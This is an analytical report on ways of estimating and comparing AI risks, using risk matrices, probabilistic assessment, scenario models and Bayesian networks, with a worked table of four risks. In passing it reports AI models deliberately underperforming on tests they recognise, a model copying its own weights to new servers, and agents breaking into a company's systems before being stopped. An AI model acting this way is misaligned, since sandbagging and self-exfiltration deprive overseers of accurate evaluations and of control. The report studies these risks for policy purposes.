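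| AI catastrophe, higher estimate | 1 in 2,000 | 10 million | 1 | 5 | 5,000 |
| AI catastrophe, lower estimate | 1 in 2 million | 10 million | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The flood ranks above the chemical leak because it has the same impact score and a higher likelihood score. Yet the leak has almost three times as many expected deaths, because it is near the top of its likelihood and impact bands, while the flood is just above the bottom of its bands.

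Cox also set a modest standard for avoiding a matrix's worst mistakes. He called it weak consistency, and it requires every risk in the top category, usually coloured red, to be larger than every risk in the bottom category, usually green. Even this rules out any matrix in which a red cell shares a side with a green one. Risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because the harm must fall as the probability rises for the risk to stay the same. The sides of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so one of these curves must cross the shared side, which puts equally large risks in both cells and breaks the rule. A matrix therefore needs a middle category between red and green, and it can't sort risks reliably within that category.

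Cox found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Matrices do worst when the more probable risks are less harmful. They can then be "worse than useless", because a random ranking would be better. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that this pattern is quite common.

The criticism applies only partly to the British register. Its bands widen by a factor of about five at each step, which limits the errors in the middle of the chart. Among risks with impact scores from 2 to 4 and likelihood scores from 2 to 5, one risk always has more expected deaths than another if its two scores add up to at least two points more. The flood and the leak are only one point apart, so this rule doesn't cover them.

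The guarantee fails in the low-likelihood, high-impact corner of the matrix, which matters most for tail risks. A likelihood score of 1 covers every probability down to zero, as the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" does, and an impact score of 5 covers every death toll above 1,000. Both estimates for the AI catastrophe therefore get the same scores, although one is far larger than every other risk in the table and the other is smaller than all of them. Adding more bands at each end would fix this only if officials could tell which band the catastrophe belongs in.

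### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers often estimate how likely a rare disaster is by working out the chance of each step that could lead to it. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and its first large example was the US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The study used fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which trace what might happen after a single failure.

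Suppose a reactor overheats only if both its main pump and its backup fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But if a flood that disables both pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening that year, the chance of overheating rises to about 11 in 10,000. Fault trees are useful partly because building one makes engineers look for common causes like the flood.

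Methods like these suit machines whose parts have known failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that these methods fit AI badly because developers can't divide a neural network into parts and measure how often each one fails, and because an AI system can fail in ways its designers never considered. The researchers propose a modified version of probabilistic risk assessment with four main stages.

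1. Assessors search for hazards by going through a list of "aspects" of the AI system. These are its capabilities, the subjects it knows about, its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and the parts of society it could affect. They consider harm from competence and from incompetence. A chatbot that knows virology well could help an attacker, for example, while one that knows it badly could give a patient dangerous advice.
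2. They trace risk pathways from these aspects to harm in society. They work forwards from what the system can do, and backwards from a harm to what would have to be true for the system to cause it.
3. They place the likelihood and the severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
4. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card, which decision makers read alongside other evidence.

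The search is probably the most useful part for an assessment that has to cover both present harms and tail risks. Going through a system's aspects one at a time should reveal less dramatic problems as well as the pandemics and loss of control that a team would find by starting from a list of well-known dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the search will still miss some risks, and recommend leaving ample room for them in the final estimate.

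The bands express rough knowledge honestly, but adding them up can obscure the harms that assessors have measured well. Suppose assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the deaths between 1 million and 10 million. The expected toll is between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year. If the same system also causes ten smaller harms with 50 deaths each a year, the total is between 600 and 10,500. Nearly all of that range comes from the catastrophe, so a reader who saw only the total would learn little about the smaller harms.

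### A scenario model of cyberattacks

Wisakanto's method surveys all the dangers of one AI system, while a scenario model covers a single kind of danger in more detail. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reviewed several scenario models, including a method by Murray and others and a set of cyberattack models by Barrett and others that uses Murray's method.

The modellers choose a few representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a way in. They divide the attack into steps and use past data to estimate how much damage it would do without AI. They ask experts how much an AI with a given benchmark score would change each estimate. The cyber models use the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time, which gives a range of yearly losses.

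Barrett's models let AI change four things: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds, and the harm done by a successful attack. Invented figures show how these combine:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attacks per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Loss from each success | £500,000 | £600,000 |
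| Expected loss per year | £20 million | £81 million |

No single change is greater than 50%, but together they quadruple the loss. Someone who looked only at whether AI made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase. Barrett's team found that AI helped attackers across the types of attack they modelled. In some scenarios it gave them new abilities, and in others it let them attack more often or brought in less skilled attackers.

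This method puts a present harm and a somewhat worse future version of it on one scale, which few of the other approaches do. It works for hacking because the estimates can start from past attacks. For an AI-assisted pandemic, even the "without AI" column would be mostly guesswork.

The range around the result also depends on how the inputs are related. Suppose the modellers are 90% sure that each of the four values in the last column lies between half and double the figure shown. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the loss is about £20 million to £324 million. If one underlying cause, such as a leap in AI capability, shifts all four values in the same direction, the range is about £5 million to £1.3 billion. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, although this is rarely justified. Checking the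 assumption is a lot of work, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson and several co-authors had earlier proposed another kind of model, a Bayesian network. It represents each uncertain fact as a point in a diagram, with arrows showing which facts affect others. For each point, the modellers supply the probability of each outcome given the points that lead to it. They can update the whole network when new evidence arrives.

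This example also uses invented numbers. Before any tests, experts think there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is highly capable at hacking. If it is, the chance of a major attack within a year is 4%, and otherwise it is 1%, so the overall chance is 1.9%. The model then passes a hacking test that 90% of highly capable models and 20% of other models pass. The chance that it is highly capable rises to 66%, and the chance of a major attack rises to 3.0%. If the government had agreed in advance to order an audit when the chance of a major attack exceeded 2.5%, the test result would trigger one.

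Jackson and colleagues designed their network for this purpose. Companies' current safety policies often use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which people can interpret differently, whereas a probability threshold is at least explicit. The network can also include defences, so a government can estimate the effect of a new safeguard.

However, the accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities people put in. In the example, a low score would reduce the chance that the model is a capable hacker to 5%. But some AI models can recognise a test and may do worse on purpose. If half of the capable models scored low for this reason, the chance after a low score would be 21%. An assessor who did not know this would still estimate 5%, and so greatly underestimate the risk.

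As Bayesian networks grow, they soon need more probabilities than experts can supply. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a separate probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent how attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

### What the modellers have not solved

Jackson and colleagues drew on the workshop of 22 specialists that also discussed simulated experts. They list the problems without claiming to solve them.

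Coverage is the hardest of these for a combined assessment. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI system can do too many things in too many settings for anyone to write a complete list. Modellers therefore choose scenarios, and a published sum of the risks in those scenarios would understate the total, just as the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range left out part of the possible rise.

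Risk models are hard to validate even for hacking. A modeller can check whether a model would have predicted past losses, but estimates of those losses vary widely. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI without saying so, it will become harder to find recent attacks made without AI to use as a baseline, and researchers may then have to rely on uplift studies. Different teams also use different kinds of diagram for the same danger, which makes it hard to tell whether they have reached different conclusions or only used different methods.

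The third problem is getting numerical estimates from experts. The workshop paper notes that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate on, and benchmarks are a poor substitute, partly because benchmarks stop being informative once most models get nearly full marks.

These problems matter less for comparing two safeguards, because many of the doubtful inputs are the same in both calculations. Jackson and colleagues also think building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because modellers have to state their assumptions and may find a step that an attacker can't avoid.

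The workshop paper covers AI-enabled cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and parts of loss of control. It leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias, though it says some of the methods might also apply to them. The British government described bias and job losses but did not score them. So neither provides a number that officials could use to compare biased hiring software with an AI-assisted pandemic.

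### What the law asks companies to do

Under Measure 3.3 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories with the most advanced models must carry out "systemic risk modelling". The code also asks them to estimate the risks. Their methods must be "state of the art", but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the code doesn't define that phrase, and researchers don't agree on what the state of the art is. Two companies could therefore both meet the requirement with risk models that can't be compared.

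California's law SB 53 is more specific about which outcomes count. According to the workshop paper, it requires developers to assess "catastrophic" risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Fifty deaths would score only 3 out of 5 for impact, or "moderate", on the British register's scale. Californian and British readers could therefore understand "catastrophic" quite differently if an assessment used the word without a number.

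EU law deals with many everyday harms separately from systemic risks. The AI Act has rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which cover risk management, data quality and human oversight. This separation is practical because the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know which employers will use it. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on such a model, the model's developer has to examine systemic risks such as large cyberattacks and the software firm has to deal with unfair rejections of job applicants, so neither company has any reason to compare the two kinds of harm.

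## Four AI risks written up under one set of rules

Governments have to compare risks that companies can treat separately, and this is much easier if someone writes up every risk in the same form. The table below is an illustration by the author and has no official standing. It applies the IPCC's 2010 rules for confidence and likelihood to four AI risks, with three additions:

- Each entry starts with a statement specific enough to turn out false.
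- Probabilities from expert surveys go in their own row, marked as judgement, so that readers don't mistake them for measured frequencies.
- Every risk gets a worst outcome, even if nobody can say how probable it is, because readers of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table tended to treat what it left out as zero.

Two of the statements rely on the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The ratings are one person's reading of the evidence. In a real panel, members would rate the evidence separately before discussing their ratings.

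| | Sexual imagery and fraud | Cyberattacks | Epidemic | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Statement** | The FBI will record higher AI-related losses for 2027 than for 2025 | The FBI will record higher losses from hacking for 2027 than for 2025, partly because of AI | AI has raised the yearly chance that people cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | AI systems will escape human control, and regaining it will be extremely costly or impossible |
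| **Harm so far** | $893 million in reported US losses and 8,029 child abuse images and videos in 2025 | $518 million in reported US losses in 2025, with or without AI | None | None this severe; one contained incident in 2026 |
| **Evidence, agreement** | Medium, high | Robust, medium | Limited, medium | Limited, low |
| **Confidence** | High | Medium | Low | None given |
| **Likelihood** | Very likely (90–100%) | Likely (66–100%) | None given | None given |
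| **Elicited probability (judgement)** | None used | None used | 1.5% a year, up from 0.3% | 10%, with no end date |
| **Worst outcome not ruled out** | Police can't tell which abused children are real | Hospitals and power grids fail for weeks | A pandemic kills millions | Humans lose control for good or die out |
| **What would change the entry** | Repeated surveys of victims | Records of whether attackers used AI | A large trial with novices | An AI agent that people try and fail to stop |

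### Fraud and sexual imagery

The $893 million comes from 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, and makes up about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The figure is probably too low, because investment scams account for $632 million of it and the FBI thinks many victims of such scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. Some errors could instead make it too high, for example if a victim mentioned AI only because the scammer had promised profits from it.

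The FBI had no AI category before 2025, so there is no trend to extend. The "very likely" is based instead on total reported losses, which rose every year from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, and on the tools for making fakes, which keep getting better and cheaper. But the statement is about what the FBI will record. As people learn to recognise AI, more complaints will mention it, even if criminals steal no more than before, so the evidence does not support reading "very likely" as a forecast of harm.

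Harm from AI-generated sexual imagery can be reported from existing counts, without a forecast. *Harm without limits* (2026), from the British charity the Internet Watch Foundation, reports that the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

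Such counts depend partly on how hard analysts search. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives a count that depends instead on victims coming forward. British children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose 2.8-fold by the analysts' count and 2.1-fold by the children's. The same charity assesses the children's reports, so the two counts are not fully independent, and some of the reported fakes may not involve AI. Still, both counts suggest that the problem more than doubled.

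The evidence is rated only "medium" because all these figures count what someone noticed. Agreement is high because Bengio et al. and the United Nations panel both treat this harm as already happening.

The worst outcome in this column has a fairly short causal chain. Internet Watch Foundation analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the event never happened. If fakes keep improving and multiplying, police could spend their time looking for children who don't exist and miss a child who is still being abused.

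### Cyberattacks, where counts and projections meet

The $518 million covers the five crimes that the FBI groups as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and the hijacking of phone numbers. Of the 10,153 complaints about these crimes, 144 (1.4%) mentioned AI. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, 16 of 3,611 complaints mentioned it.

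These figures are very weak evidence of how often hackers use AI. The victim of a voice clone may notice something odd about the voice, but a company with locked files can't tell whether a chatbot helped write the code that locked them. The statement therefore has two parts. Anyone can check the first, that losses will rise, in the FBI's figures. The second, that AI will be part of the reason, needs other evidence. Climate scientists similarly establish first that the world has warmed and then work out how much of the warming people caused.

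On the second part, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but couldn't establish how much this had increased the number or severity of attacks. They judged that AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords in 2024 and 2025 was limited and probably secondary to other causes. The evidence of use is therefore robust, but agreement on the effect is only medium, and confidence is also medium.

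The likelihood is rated "likely" rather than "very likely" because data breaches account for 84% of the losses, and a few very large breaches can change a year's total. The total also leaves out much of the damage. The FBI's ransomware figure, $32 million, normally excludes lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no loss.

Even so, the rules work better here than anywhere else in the table. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can base their judgements on decades of breach reports and records of software flaws. Models of future attacks, such as those by Barrett's team, start from the same kind of data and give their results in money. Once the FBI publishes its figures for 2027, anyone can compare them with the forecast.

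The last row of the table would have been useful in 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that nobody had reported a real attack in which AI carried out every step. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without a human directing each step. If the February edition had listed such an event as a reason to revise its finding, officials would have known then that the wording was out of date.

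The worst outcome would require AI agents to find a flaw in widely used software, attack thousands of networks before their owners could install a fix, and disable systems that hospitals or power companies can't quickly replace. Defenders can use the same abilities, because a company that finds a flaw first can repair it. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

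"Likely" in the table applies to the statement in the first row, but someone reading down the column could think it applies to the failure of the power grid. The table gives no likelihood for any of the four worst outcomes, even in the two columns with good counts. The worst outcomes of a present harm can be as poorly understood as those of an epidemic, and a table with one likelihood per risk makes this hard to see.

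### An epidemic: low confidence and a number

No one is known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help, so the evidence is limited to tests, uplift studies and causal arguments. Some of it concerns specialised biological software rather than chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. They also describe an experiment that used an AI model to design a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people.

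Agreement is medium. Most of the specialists surveyed in 2025 thought that a sufficiently capable model would raise the risk, but experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have training. Under the IPCC's rules, a finding with limited evidence and medium agreement can have a confidence level but not a likelihood.

The elicited figure comes from the same specialists and assumes no new safeguards. It covers all epidemics that people cause, with or without AI, so AI's share is only the increase over the risk without AI. A chance of 1.5% a year is "very unlikely" in the IPCC's vocabulary, but if it stays the same for 50 years, the probability of at least one such epidemic is 53%, or "about as likely as not".

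The 1.5% stays out of the likelihood row because, as Jackson and colleagues note, researchers cannot yet check such estimates against real outcomes. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the lack of such checks makes it especially important to train the experts in calibration and record where they disagree.

The worst outcome requires someone who wants it or is very careless. That person would have to get useful advice despite a model's safeguards, obtain the materials despite screening, and produce something that spreads between people. Health authorities would then have to fail to contain it. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about the middle steps. A large uplift study with novices could help settle the first of these, whether the person could get useful advice.

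### Loss of control: the empty cell

The table uses Bengio and colleagues' definition, which covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The companies stopped OpenAI's agents, so that incident is better classed as a near miss.

The causal steps are the three conditions already described: capability, harmful tendencies and opportunity. Laboratory results on capability are mixed. In one test, researchers gave a model what they said were its own code and parameters, and it copied them to new servers. In other tests, models could not pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

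Bengio and colleagues also wrote that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough. At that point, the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about two and a half hours. The United Nations panel's July report cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would reach 8 to 20 hours within a year, so this part of the entry was probably out of date well before the next annual edition.

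An experiment with a simple game shows how an unwanted tendency can arise. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to go to that place rather than to get the coin. Experts' main disagreements include whether more capable systems will acquire harmful goals in this way.

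The third condition is easier to observe. Bengio and colleagues divide it into the importance of the systems an AI can affect, the channels through which it can reach them, and the actions it is allowed to take. A government could count how many agents are allowed to move money or to run code in a power company's network. This would show whether opportunities for losing control were increasing, but not the probability of losing it.

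The IPCC's rules allow only those two ratings when evidence is limited and agreement is low. The 10% in the judgement row doesn't help much, because it comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

The likelihood row goes "very likely", "likely", "none given", "none given". Under the rules, "none given" means that experts can't agree on a likelihood, and some of those experts think the likelihood of loss of control is high. The row is misleading because it looks like a descending scale with loss of control at the bottom.

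### Three ways to fill the blank

**A wide range from expert surveys.** In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of non-zero estimates for extinction caused by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. Officials can quote whichever end of that range suits their budget. Most readers will look for the middle, which can be calculated in at least two ways. The midpoint is 18.5%. The geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top, is 0.06%. The midpoint is about 300 times the geometric mean, and neither is what a typical participant thought.

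Publishing each expert's answer separately would let readers see whether the range came from experts who were all unsure or from two confident groups who disagreed, which a merged range hides. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) collects a best guess and an interval from each expert, so its estimates could be published this way.

A storyline can make an outcome seem more probable than it is, and it can also create false reassurance. If a storyline describes an AI agent that escapes by renting servers, and cloud companies respond with stricter identity checks, officials might consider the problem solved. But an agent inside a bank or a power company could do great damage without copying itself. To prevent this false reassurance, assessors would need several storylines that don't all depend on the same step.

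**The words "not assessed"** are at least not a false claim about the probability, but a reader could take them to mean that nobody has looked, when experts have looked and disagreed. A spreadsheet's sum function also skips cells that contain text, so an official who adds up expected losses gets the same total as if the assessors had entered zero. "Assessed, but the evidence supports no probability" is more accurate, though the spreadsheet would skip that too.

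The longer phrase seems the best of the three for the likelihood cell, because the survey range can go in the judgement row and the storylines in the worst-outcome row. An official who has to rank the risks can then do the calculation with both ends of the survey range and see whether the decision changes. For loss of control it often will, and the official will then need a policy on caution, which assessors can't supply.

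### Deaths, money and lost rights

The table has no row for severity, although most risk registers have one. To add one, an assessor would need to convert different kinds of harm into a single unit. At the $2.2 million per death implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's AI dashboard, the $893 million in AI-related losses equals about 406 deaths. AI's share of the epidemic risk, at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, equals at least $2.6 billion. On these figures the epidemic risk is about three times as serious, but they compare American losses with a worldwide risk.

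The ranking depends on the count as well as the probability. If AI played some part in every investment scam reported to the FBI, AI-related losses would be $8.9 billion, more than three times the figure for the epidemic. At $10 million per death, the epidemic would be ahead again, at $12 billion. Both rates per death fall within the range that the British risk register's thresholds imply, so officials could defend either ranking.

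Converting every harm into money also hides who loses the money. People aged 60 and over made 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, an average of about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $40,000 across all AI-related complaints. A retired person who loses that much may be unable to earn it back.

Converting harms to money works worst for lost rights. The FBI received 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children in 2025, with reported losses totaling $9,866, or about $46 each. That makes this one of the smallest harms in the FBI's figures when measured in money. The Internet Watch Foundation describes every AI-generated image of child sexual abuse as a violation of a child's basic rights to safety and dignity, and hardly anyone would think $46 measures that violation. Courts sometimes award money for lost dignity, so a conversion is possible. But an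 award depends on a country's laws and on what the defendant did, and few people would accept it as the price at which a government may let the abuse continue.

Experts can rate the severity of harms directly instead of putting an explicit price on them, which lets a study cover harms that have no market price. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk would be over five years, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to failures of AI systems. But anyone who rates the severity of both discrimination and a deadly system failure has to decide how they compare, and two experts can give the same rating while disagreeing considerably about how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of the other.

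A separate column for each kind of harm makes these choices visible:

| | Deaths | Money | Rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual imagery and fraud | No reliable count | $893 million reported in the US in 2025 | 2.2% of people surveyed in ten countries said someone had made intimate images of them |
| Cyberattacks | No reliable count | $518 million reported in the US in 2025 | Exposure of private records |
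| Epidemic | More than 100,000, by definition | No estimate used | Emergency limits on movement and work |
| Loss of control | From none to everyone | No meaningful figure | Possibly a permanent loss of self-government |

A severity column based on deaths would undercount both sexual deepfakes and loss of control, which people usually treat as opposite ends of the AI debate. Deepfakes mostly harm people's dignity and safety. Loss of control might kill everyone, but it could also leave people alive and unable to decide how they are governed, in which case the column would show zero.
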